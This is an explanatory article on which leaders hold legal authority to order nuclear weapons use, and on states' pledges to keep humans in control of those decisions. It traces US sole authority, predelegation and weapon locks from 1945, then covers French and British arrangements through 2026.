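# Who can order the use of nuclear weapons: national statements that the decision rests with the leader alone

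## What the statements say and who makes them

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Most have said publicly who may decide to use these weapons, nearly always naming one political leader or a body under that leader. All except North Korea and Israel have also made some form of human-control pledge, a public statement that people, not machines, will decide on nuclear use. Israel does not acknowledge that it has a nuclear arsenal, so it has no official position on who commands it.

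The figure of seven comes from *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet that the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, last reviewed in July 2026. The figure is recent. Less than a year earlier, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) still listed Russia and India, along with Israel and North Korea, as states with no clear official stance on artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear forces. Russia and India both made statements in 2026. The figure is also slightly generous, because Pakistan has told the United Nations that it supports the principle and urges nuclear-armed states to endorse it, which is a little short of a promise about its own forces.

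"Leader" is a safer term than "head of state" for the person who holds the decision to use nuclear weapons, because that person may instead be a head of government. People often picture nuclear use as one dramatic decision by a head of state, as the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan remarked in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). That description fits the American, Russian and French presidents, but not Britain, where the monarch is head of state and the prime minister decides, or India and Pakistan, which have presidents but where the prime minister leads the decision. In China, according to the AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, launch authority belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. Xi Jinping is also China's president, but on this account his launch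 authority does not come from the presidency.

### Who decides, and what may not decide

"Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons" is an authority statement. It identifies the person or body with the right to decide, and so rules out everyone else, including generals, ministers and submarine crews. "No machine will make the decision" is a human-control pledge. It rules out a machine but leaves open which human decides. People probably confuse the two because both emphasise a human role in the decision, but neither implies the other.

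Suppose a country's constitution reserves nuclear use to the president. The president signs an order to switch on a computer system that will fire the country's missiles if sensors detect nuclear explosions on its soil and communication with the capital is lost. Two years later, the sensors mistake an industrial accident for a nuclear explosion after a storm has cut the lines to the capital, and the missiles launch. The president used the reserved power in advance, for a case the president never saw. Reserving the decision to the president does not settle whether the president must judge the particular attack, so a lawyer could defend the automatic system even against the objection that the president only chose a rule and the machine decided the case.

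Suppose a second country has pledged that no machine will ever decide on nuclear use. Its government has also given certain commanders advance permission to order nuclear use in stated conditions, which is called predelegation. A colonel at a missile base loses contact with the capital, believes that an attack has begun, and orders a launch. The country has kept its pledge because a human made the decision, even though the leader knew nothing about it.

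The American formula since 2022 both promises a human role in carrying out nuclear decisions and specifies that those decisions are made "by the President". The wording that the United States shares with Britain and France refers instead to "sovereign decisions", which ties the decision to a state and lets each state choose who makes it.

### From warning to launch

It matters which moment a statement covers, because the leader's decision comes late in a long process. Shanahan describes the decision as the culmination of work by many interdependent systems. American doctrine separates the authority to direct nuclear forces from the means of exercising it, which are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry orders to the forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. Procedures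 differ between countries, but the order of events is roughly the same.

The first stage is warning, when satellites and radars detect a possible missile launch and operators and software assess whether it is an attack. False alarms start at this stage, and several occurred during the Cold War.

Officers and ministers then tell the leader what they think is happening and what the options are. Most of this work happens long before any crisis. In the United States, as Su and colleagues describe, military commands nominate and vet the targets and the secretary of defense approves the plans, so a president with only minutes to decide chooses from options that other people prepared. India has an executive council that gives advice and a political council that alone can authorise use. An American president does not have to consult anyone, so in a sudden crisis there may be no advice at all.

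Authorisation is the political decision to use nuclear weapons. A person who can make that decision without anyone else's consent has sole authority. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), the American president has sole authority, and no one in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully block the president's order.

Everything after that is execution, which begins when the order is sent, usually with instructions on targets and timing, and with codes. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), which compares all nine nuclear-armed states, distinguishes authenticating codes, which prove that the person giving the order has the legal right to give it, from enabling codes, which unlock the missile or warhead. A leader's codes may therefore confirm who is giving the order without unlocking a weapon.

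Most nuclear-armed states apply some version of the two-person rule at launch, the final step, and at other points along the chain. Lewis and Tertrais found that the phrase covers several arrangements: two people who must turn keys or enter parts of a code together, a second official who must be present to verify the order, or two separate chains of command, for example one for launchers and one for warheads. In most nuclear-armed states, possibly all, legal authority sits much higher in the chain than the physical ability to fire. The leader cannot launch a missile personally, and the crews who can do so jointly have no right to until they receive a valid order.

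Because of this split, reserving the decision to the leader protects against accidents and rogue officers, and a single technician who panics cannot do much. The protection is weaker against a valid order that rests on a mistake, since authentication checks where the order came from, not whether the leader had good information. States also have a reason not to make the checks too strict, because extra checks that help prevent use without a proper order can also get in the way when there is one. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, in which the weapons must always fire on a proper order, even after a surprise attack, and never without one.

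The chain shows how little of the process some statements reach.

| Link | Authority statement ("only the leader decides") | Pledge on "the decision to use" | Pledge on "informing and executing" decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Not covered | Not covered | Covered where the action is "critical" |
| Advice | Not covered | Not covered | Covered where the action is "critical" |
| Authorisation | Covered: fixes who decides | Covered: a human decides | Takes a human decision for granted |
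| Transmission | Rules out orders from anyone else | Not covered | Covered where the action is "critical" |
| Launch | Leaves the method open | Not covered | Covered where the action is "critical" |

Presidents Biden and Xi used the narrow wording in 2024. The United States, Britain and France had used the broad wording two years earlier. It looks far stronger because it covers the steps from radar detection to launch, but its strength depends on the word "critical", and Su and colleagues found that no state has yet fully spelled out which actions count. A government might treat software that sorts radar tracks as critical to informing the decision, or as routine data processing. This ambiguity matters most for the early steps. Shanahan (2026) argued in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, a speech given a year after his article, that the gravest danger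 may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe, more than from AI with direct authority over the weapons.

### In, on and out of the loop

Governments and experts often use an engineering term for the pledge, promising to keep a "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association bases its definition on one the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012 for weapons that can find targets by themselves. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person selects the target and authorises the attack. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person steps in to stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system runs from start to finish on its own.

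For nuclear weapons, the difference between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop" is what happens when nobody responds. A system might draft a launch order after a warning of attack. With a human in the loop, an officer must approve the order before it is sent, so nothing happens if she is dead, cut off or undecided. With a human on the loop, the order is sent after, say, five minutes unless she cancels it, so her failure to respond leads to a launch. A government could describe either arrangement as human control. The nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions, and Su and colleagues note that one state may equate human control with a human in the loop while another means a human on the loop.

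A promise of "a human in the loop" does not by itself specify which steps involve a person. A country may require a crew to turn two keys at launch but have a warning system that classifies radar signals without anyone looking at the raw data. No person is then involved at the step where a false belief that an attack is under way could begin.

Even the American wording is unsettled. In its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, the Pentagon calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who favour that language object that "in the loop" suggests a person who steers the weapon from launch to impact, which is nearly impossible in practice. The United States still kept the stricter "in the loop" wording for nuclear use in its 2022 posture review. On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to the Washington Examiner's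 *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). In November, with the definitions still open, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) called for security agreements that would turn human launch authority from a broad principle into working safeguards.

### How much weight a statement carries

A statement's weight depends on how hard it is to change and whom it binds, so the same sentence counts for more in a constitution than in a television interview.

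A constitution is the hardest kind of statement to change, and it binds the leader as well as everyone below. But constitutions tend to leave out who can order the use of nuclear weapons. The American and French constitutions put the president at the head of the armed forces and do not mention nuclear weapons, so the president's power to order their use is an inference from an older, more general power. Lewis and Tertrais write that the American president has sole authority "by tradition, if not by right."

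A statute also binds the leader for as long as it stands, but a legislature can amend it by an ordinary vote, so how much it restrains the leader depends on the legislature. North Korea adopted a law on nuclear use in 2022, but its parliament does not act against its leader. A statute's wording matters too. In its defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action in executing the president's nuclear decisions. This is the only pledge in legislation among those the Arms Control Association lists, but it states a policy without prohibiting anything, and it covers only the execution of the president's decisions.

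Decrees differ in that the leader usually issues them. A decree binds officers and officials, but the leader can replace it by signing another, so it works better for stopping a general from acting alone than for restraining the president who signed it. Published doctrine, such as posture reviews, defence strategies and white papers, ranks below decrees. These documents guide military planning and foreign governments' expectations until the next government writes its own. The categories overlap. Russia's president, for example, approved the country's 2024 nuclear doctrine by decree.

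The remaining forms are mainly addressed to other countries. Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) normally meet every five years at a Review Conference to review how they are carrying out the treaty. The United States, Russia and France all included language on human control in their national reports to the 2026 conference. These reports create no legal duty, but other governments can quote them to the states that submitted them at the next conference. The states at the 2026 conference failed to reach consensus, as Flatoff, Liang and Clarke (2026) reported in *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*. This does not affect the national reports, because each is one government's own statement and never depended on consensus.

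One advantage of a joint statement over a national report is that no party can reword it alone. But any party can stop honouring it, and Shanahan describes the understanding between Biden and Xi as nonbinding. Negotiation can also remove commitments from a joint text before anyone signs it. An early draft of the US-led 2023 Political Declaration on military AI included a sentence on human control of nuclear use, which was dropped after officials from states without nuclear weapons questioned it. According to Su and colleagues, some of these officials worried that the sentence might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

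Several states have put their authority statements into law or decree. The human-control pledges are almost all in doctrine or less formal statements, and the newest example is the least formal, a remark by an official. On 20 November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the claim the next day. Bessent does not command forces, and his remark was a spoken summary rather than an agreed text. He referred to "major military actions" and, in the quoted remarks, did not mention nuclear weapons.

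## 1945 to 1962: the American president takes the decision

Army officers wrote the order under which the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the secretary of war approved it. President Harry Truman took sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons only after the bombings.

### From the generals to the president

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, drafted the strike order, and Thomas Handy, the acting army chief of staff, issued it on 25 July 1945. In the Office of the Chief of Staff's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945), Handy told Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces, to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. More bombs were to follow on the same cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Spaatz therefore needed no further permission to drop a second or third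 bomb.

Historians differ on how much Truman decided. The Department of Energy's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)* treats it as obvious that he gave the ultimate authorisation, although the bombing order mentions only the approval of General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Truman never approved it in writing. Groves later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference", as quoted in *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* on the website The President and the Bomb. Truman's journal suggests a slightly larger role. On the day of the order, he wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at military targets and not at women and children. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, thinks Truman sincerely misunderstood the plan, and doubts that he knew two bombs would fall within days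 of each other.

On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves (1945) reported to Marshall that the project had gained four days in manufacture and that the next bomb should be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the page that the bomb was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, treats Marshall's note as reflecting Truman's claim to personal control over any future use.

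Despite the halt, Truman was still considering a third atomic attack on 14 August, hours before he received Japan's surrender notice, according to a British telegram that the National Security Archive posted as *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017). The Archive is a private research centre in Washington that gets government documents declassified.

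The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) transferred all atomic weapons and their parts to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and allowed the president to direct it to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The armed forces could not use weapons they did not hold, so this arrangement gave the president practical control over their use, even though no written rule said who could authorise it.

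Officials knew that no rule established who could order the use of nuclear weapons. Early in 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who was planning the force that became Strategic Air Command, expected orders to come from a very high level, "probably" the president. In May 1948 the secretary of the army, Kenneth Royall, asked for a study of who could authorise use, and suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might authorise it on their own initiative. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it.

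The military then asked for custody of the bombs. Wellerstein (2025) describes a tense White House meeting on 21 July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, argued that divided control risked confusion and delay in a surprise attack, and that those who would use the weapon in combat needed to handle it beforehand. Truman answered that "this isn't a military weapon", because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused. He seems to have kept the decision for himself because he distrusted the military's eagerness to use the bomb, and constitutional arguments for the arrangement came later.

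The National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, answered Royall that September in a top-secret paper, NSC-30. Paragraph 13 gave the decision on using atomic weapons in war to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". Truman tacitly approved the paper, which appears to be the first formal American policy to establish the president's sole authority. NSC-30 set no conditions on his choice and did not require him to seek advice.

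NSC 30 otherwise recommended against deciding in advance whether, when or in what circumstances the United States would use the bomb, partly because news that the question was being debated might lead Soviet officials to doubt American resolve. It also said that nobody could forecast the circumstances of a war well enough to choose weapons for it, and warned that "a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster". Within nine years, President Dwight Eisenhower was approving advance instructions for the use of nuclear weapons.

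### "By law, only the President"

The White House announced the rule two years after NSC-30, to correct what Truman had said at a press conference. He met reporters on the morning of 30 November 1950, just after Chinese troops had forced United Nations forces in Korea to retreat. According to the transcript at the Truman Library (1950), he promised to take whatever steps the military situation required, and a reporter asked whether that included the atomic bomb. "That includes every weapon that we have," Truman replied, adding that its use had always been under active consideration. When another reporter asked about targets, he said that the military people would have to decide. Finally, he said that the field commander would "have charge of the use of the weapons", and that this was nothing new.

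That commander was General Douglas MacArthur, whom critics in the European press were already accusing of exceeding his authority. Truman's listeners could conclude that an atomic attack was close and that MacArthur would choose when to make it. The Oregon Statesman (1950) reported that the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, told the House of Commons that Britain wanted the fullest consultation before any decision and that he would go to Washington.

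Later that day the White House issued a clarification stating that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb". Officials added that Truman had not done so. If he did, the field commander would have "charge of the tactical delivery of the weapon". The clarification replaced Truman's word "use" with "tactical delivery", which left MacArthur to carry out any atomic attack but returned the power to authorise it to the president.

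The words "by law" were wrong or at best a strained reading of the Atomic Energy Act, the only statute they could plausibly refer to. A White House spokesman did point to the Atomic Energy Commission's legal custody of the bombs, according to the newspaper report *Truman's Statement Clarified* (Papers Past). This reading has some merit, because the president alone could direct the commission to hand weapons over, "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense". The armed forces had no complete nuclear weapon in November 1950, so MacArthur could not have used one unless Truman acted first.

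But the Act regulated the delivery of bombs to the armed forces and had no rule on who could order their use after that. Under the Act, a president could have delivered a hundred bombs and let a general decide whether to use them. The rule that only the president decides came from NSC-30, which was executive policy. A president could qualify that policy alone and in secret, whereas amending a statute would have required Congress.

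The legal argument also depended on civilians holding the weapons, but the military soon held most of them. In 1951 Truman let the military have nine complete weapons on Guam. In September 1952 he approved a procedure that let the Defense Department hold some weapons but use them only after the president authorised the secretary of defense to do so. Under Eisenhower, civilian custody declined because of the demand for readiness and new designs with the nuclear core sealed inside. When he left office in January 1961, the United States had more than 18,000 nuclear weapons, and the military physically held 90 per cent of them.

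The claim was also useful in dealing with allies. A 1943 agreement had required the United States to get Britain's consent before using the bomb against a third country, but the two governments cancelled it in 1948. In a position paper for Attlee's visit, now published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, American officials repeated that "by law only he [the president] can authorize its use". Attlee received a statement that Truman wished to keep him informed.

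### Permission in advance

A weakness of sole authority is that an enemy can kill the one person who holds it. By the mid-1950s a Soviet attack on Washington might have left American forces with thousands of weapons and nobody entitled to order their use. Eisenhower's solution was predelegation, which meant authorising others in advance to use the weapons. In March 1956 he approved a sentence in a secret policy paper that reserved to the president any authorisation "given in advance" (The President and the Bomb, *Basic National Security Policy*). That month he also asked the State and Defense Departments for a policy on giving advance authorisation.

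The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that in late 1956 Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and, in late 1959, detailed instructions for the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command, among others. These commanders could use nuclear weapons when urgency and circumstances did not allow the president or a successor to decide.

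*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that Eisenhower worried about the wording of the instructions and revised drafts so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He told officials in June 1958 that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He did not want senior commanders to pass the authority down without his specific approval, and any authority they used would lapse once they could reach the president or a successor. But the instructions did not clearly distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun US troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

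President Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964 that he understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. That September, his national security adviser summarised it for him in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (Bundy, 1964), which listed four emergencies.

| Emergency | Contact with the president | Permitted targets |
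|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or from space | Not required if the delay would prevent a defence | Military targets in the air |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not required if the delay would prevent a defence | Military targets at sea or in the air |
| Nuclear attack on the United States that calls for retaliation | Commander must make every effort | The Soviet Union |
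| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort that does not endanger the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Bundy attributed the looser rule for air and sea targets, where civilians were least likely to die, to Eisenhower's belief that nuclear use was much less serious when it hit only military forces. The instructions also left each commander to judge whether the emergency had begun, perhaps after losing contact with everyone who could correct a mistake.

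In January 1961 Bundy warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide on a launch. But a year later he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions.

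A record of a White House meeting on 14 October 1968 makes the arrangement look more dangerous than Bundy's summary did. According to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012), the instructions then called for a nearly automatic full strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental and no matter which country was responsible. Bundy had not mentioned China. The 1964 instructions remain so heavily censored that outsiders cannot tell whether he simplified them or the war plans turned a limited permission into a much larger strike. Johnson's advisers called the arrangement dangerous, and the day after the meeting he approved changes that allowed a limited response against the country responsible and called for a conventional reply to a conventional attack.

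### Locks on the weapons

Until the early 1960s, control over many weapons depended on people following orders. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, quotes an account of inspectors who visited allied airfields in Germany and Turkey where American weapons were kept. They found foreign pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with operational nuclear bombs, ready to take off at the first warning. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked the sentry in Germany what he would do if the pilot took off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, one of the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

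Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, and he stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to lock them. On 6 June 1962 he signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, committing the government to buy locking devices for every nuclear weapon deployed to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces.

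The device, a permissive action link (PAL), is a coded lock on the weapon. In a document that the National Security Archive holds, a task force had described the idea to Kennedy's government as a combination lock. The weapon's custodians would receive the combination only when someone authorised firing. In an early version for missiles, the crew plugged a portable device into the weapon and entered a four-digit number to close an electromechanical switch. Later versions used six- or twelve-digit codes, and permanently disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock.

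Before permissive action links (PALs), a pilot or missile crew who ignored the rule that the president decides broke the law but could still have a working bomb. With a PAL, they also needed a code that they did not have. The lock opens for anyone who enters the correct code, whether or not they have a right to it. It protects the president's decision only while the codes stay with people who are waiting for that decision. A commander who held both the codes and advance permission could open it without a further order from Washington.

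Many weapons had no such lock. NSAM 160 covered only weapons for NATO commands, and in August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on PALs for Minuteman, its land-based intercontinental missile, as Rizzuto notes in *Permissive link for Minuteman*. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey had no PALs. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the US commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. In 1974, when two NATO members clashed, the secretary of defense learned that many short-range weapons still lacked PALs, and installing them took another two years. Bombers and land-based strategic missiles had their own coded controls by about 1977.

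The navy resisted PALs the longest. Its weapons at sea ran little risk of capture, no foreign crews had custody of them, and a submarine might be unable to receive a code when it needed one. The navy relied instead on procedures that involved several keys and most of the crew, and submarines received a coded control only later. The military's wider resistance to PALs fits the "always/never" dilemma. According to Bellovin, commanders came to accept PALs because locked weapons could be safely dispersed in a crisis, which made them harder to destroy or capture.

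### What Johnson told the public

Predelegation became an election issue in 1964, when the Republican candidate for president, Barry Goldwater, spoke about it publicly. President Johnson answered on 16 September in *Remarks in Seattle on the Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1964), saying that the release of nuclear weapons "would come by Presidential decision alone". He also said that codes and electronic devices prevented any unauthorised action, though he acknowledged that permissive action links (PALs) were fitted to only "several" weapons.

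Johnson had approved the emergency instructions less than six months earlier. On 22 September, Bundy told him that the position he had taken in Seattle was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception". Bundy advised him to admit that presidential instructions existed for some very specialised contingencies, but Johnson did not correct the record.

Johnson's speech was defensible on a literal reading, because a president had approved the predelegation instructions in advance. But voters would naturally have understood him to mean that no general could start a nuclear war without asking him. The White House had made almost the same claim in 1950, before any predelegation existed, and it was then correct about who decided. By 1964 the claim was misleading, and the public could not have known this because the instructions were secret. North Korea, by contrast, has published its provision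 for nuclear use after an attack on its leadership.

Eisenhower had insisted on that secrecy. Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The historian David Rosenberg published perhaps the first reference to the instructions in 1983, and the National Security Archive obtained the first substantial documents in 1998. A government appeals panel released most of Eisenhower's instructions on 4 April 2001. The Defense Department's representative objected to full release, apparently because some passages related to war plans still in effect.

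It is unclear how long predelegation lasted. Bruce Blair, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, found evidence that it continued at least until the late 1980s. In 1998 the White House declined to comment, but other sources said parts of the arrangement still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. In 2012 Burr found that the public record still did not show whether predelegation had survived in some form or been replaced by plans to keep a presidential successor alive.

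## 1964 to 2026: France, Britain and Russia name who decides

France, Britain and Russia each say publicly that one person decides on nuclear use. France has set out this rule by decree since 1964. Russia states it in a doctrine that the president approves by decree, and British governments state it in policy papers and in answers to Parliament. None of the three publishes its full arrangements for when the leader is dead or cannot be reached.

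### France: from a decree about bombers to the Defence Code

Decree no. 64-46 of 14 January 1964 organised the strategic air forces, which carried all of France's nuclear weapons at the time. It made their commander, a general, responsible for carrying out operations "sur ordre d'engagement donné par le Président de la République" (on an engagement order given by the president). "Engagement" is the official French word for nuclear use. The decree did not say that only the president could give such an order.

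The decree concerned only aircraft, which became awkward as France built other weapons. The first French missile submarine went on patrol in January 1972. Pelopidas (2019) explains in *France*, a study of the country's nuclear command system, that officials read the decree as if it covered every French nuclear weapon, and that only Decree no. 96-520 of 12 June 1996 made this wider authority formal. Until then, the president's authority over the submarines depended on that reading and on two general articles of the 1958 constitution: Article 5, which makes the president the guarantor of national independence and territorial integrity, and Article 15, which makes the president head of the armed forces.

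The 1996 decree covers the nuclear forces as a whole. Article 5, which Rocha (2024) quotes in *Les systèmes de commandement, contrôle et communications nucléaires (NC3)*, makes the chief of the defence staff, France's most senior officer, responsible for "l'exécution de l'ordre d'engagement donné par le Président". Again, the president gives the order and an officer must carry it out. Pelopidas notes that reversing the decree would require the president's own signature.

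These rules are now in the Defence Code, which collects French statutes and regulations on defence. *La subordination du militaire au politique* (2023), on the government website Chemins de mémoire, cites article R. 1411-5 for the president's power to order nuclear use. The "R" marks a regulation, which the government can amend without a vote in Parliament.

The most revealing wording is in a decree of 16 July 2007 on the inspection of nuclear weapons, printed in the Bulletin officiel des armées (2007), which rewrote part of the Code. It requires the state's controls to guarantee the president that he can use the nuclear forces at any moment, and that nobody can use them "sans ordre de sa part ou d'une autorité de dévolution légitimement investie" (without an order from him or from a lawfully invested successor authority). These guarantees match the two halves of the always/never dilemma.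 The second comes close to a rule that only the president decides, but it also allows a successor to give the order.

The French prime minister has no part in the decision but is responsible for checks on it, which the Code calls *contrôle gouvernemental* (government control). According to the Ministère des Armées' 2026 brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, the prime minister assures the president that the weapons are protected, that the forces can act only as the president has directed, and that only the president can give the final order.

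Pelopidas describes the order's likely route. The president would probably give it from Jupiter, a command post under the Élysée Palace, or from a post that travels with the president. It would go through an operations centre in Paris to the chief of the defence staff and, after a validity check, to the forces. For weapons on aircraft, the centre must also authorise a special branch of the military police, which guards the warheads and answers to the defence minister. In the air force's two-seat jets, the navigator then unlocks a government-controlled box and the pilot fires.

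Accounts differ slightly on the role of senior officers. Pelopidas writes that a decision must involve the president, the chief of the defence staff and the president's private chief of staff. Rocha thinks both officers would take part but the president would keep the final authority. The then chief of the defence staff wrote in Revue Défense Nationale (2015) that his duties included preparing the plans for using the weapons and checking that the forces were able to act. Those are the duties of someone who carries out a decision, and no published French text gives either officer a veto.

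### If the French president cannot act

Article 7 of the French constitution passes the president's functions to the president of the Senate if the office falls vacant, and to the government if the Senate president cannot act either. The stand-in cannot call a referendum or dissolve the National Assembly, but the article makes no exception for nuclear weapons, so authority over them presumably passes with the rest. If the president is incapacitated, the government must first ask the Constitutional Council to confirm this by an absolute majority. That procedure suits a stroke or a long illness, but the Council might not have time to meet during a missile attack.

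The "successor authority" in the 2007 decree may be the Senate president, or it may be someone a president has chosen for emergencies. Outsiders cannot tell, because under the decree the prime minister sets out how government control works in an order that is not published.

Succession weakens the official argument for the president's authority. The defence ministry's brochure bases the legitimacy of that authority on direct election by universal suffrage. The president of the Senate, who is next in line, has no such mandate, because senators choose the Senate president, and local councillors and other officeholders choose nearly all the senators.

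Under devolution, a successor takes over the leader's office and its powers, whereas under predelegation, a commander has advance permission but remains a subordinate. France officially maintains that its presidents do not delegate. Rocha reports that some foreign scholars still class France among the states that give the military standing control, but that French analysts disagree, pointing to political checks all along the chain.

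The French analysts probably know the procedures better, but their evidence comes largely from the state. Pelopidas points out that France has no freedom of information act and that a 2008 law lets the government keep documents on nuclear weapons secret permanently. Officials also have reason to describe the system as flawless, since they want enemies to believe retaliation is certain and citizens to believe an accident is impossible. Pelopidas cites Lyndon Johnson's misleading campaign statements of 1964 as a warning.

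### Macron's speech of 2 March 2026

President Emmanuel Macron restated the French rule at Île Longue, the submarine base in Brittany, while offering allies a closer connection with French nuclear forces. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), he said that the ultimate decision belongs to the president alone ("la décision ultime revient au seul président de la République"). The word *seul* ("alone") makes the rule clearer here than in the articles about carrying out an order.

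Macron called the offer "forward deterrence". Allies could take part in French nuclear exercises and support them with conventional forces, and parts of France's strategic air forces could deploy temporarily on allied territory. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), an analysis from a Warsaw research centre, lists the possible hosts as Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden. It adds that France does not envisage stationing nuclear weapons in those countries. Macron did not say in the speech whether the deployed jets would carry their nuclear missiles.

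He said France would not share the ultimate decision, its planning or its execution. A French Rafale jet on a Polish airfield would therefore be under the same chain of command as one in France. Poland could presumably refuse to let it take off, but it could not order a strike. NATO's arrangement for American bombs in Europe gives allies a larger role because several supply aircraft that can carry the bombs, but the United States keeps control of the weapons.

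France also decides for itself what would justify an order. It considers using nuclear weapons only to protect its "vital interests", which it deliberately leaves undefined, and Macron said that France would not share the task of defining them. Allies would get regular political talks on threats and escalation, but not a guarantee in the strict sense, which he thought would lower the threshold for nuclear use. According to the ministry's brochure, a president may take allied interests into account, provided that the decision remains sovereign.

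Ifri (2026), the French Institute of International Relations, called Macron's insistence on these limits a necessary precaution, because French parties on both the left and the right had criticised the plan before the speech.

Macron said that the decision belonged to the president "by virtue of our Constitution". The French constitution does not mention nuclear weapons, so his claim resembles the White House's "by law" claim of 1950, but France does have a decree and a code that refer to the president's order. The speech creates no legal duty, but it carries unusual weight because the ministry's brochure calls the latest presidential speech the "only reference on nuclear doctrine" ("seule référence en matière de doctrine nucléaire"). A later president can therefore change the doctrine by giving another speech.

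### Britain: "only the Prime Minister"

No British statute or decree specifies who can order the use of nuclear weapons. The power comes from the royal prerogative, a set of old Crown powers over matters such as the armed forces that ministers now exercise. Governments announce in policy documents who holds it.

Britain's wording has barely changed in recent years. The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* said of nuclear weapons that "only the Prime Minister can authorise their use", a rule meant to ensure that "political control is maintained at all times". The newest official text, *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (August 2026), reads, "Only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of our nuclear weapons." An older government booklet had the same sentence but added "even if deployed as part of a NATO response".

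The missing clause probably means nothing, because the new booklet describes itself as a summary and its sentence directly follows a passage about NATO. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, had also made the NATO point in the House of Commons on 2 February 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Deterrent* (2026).

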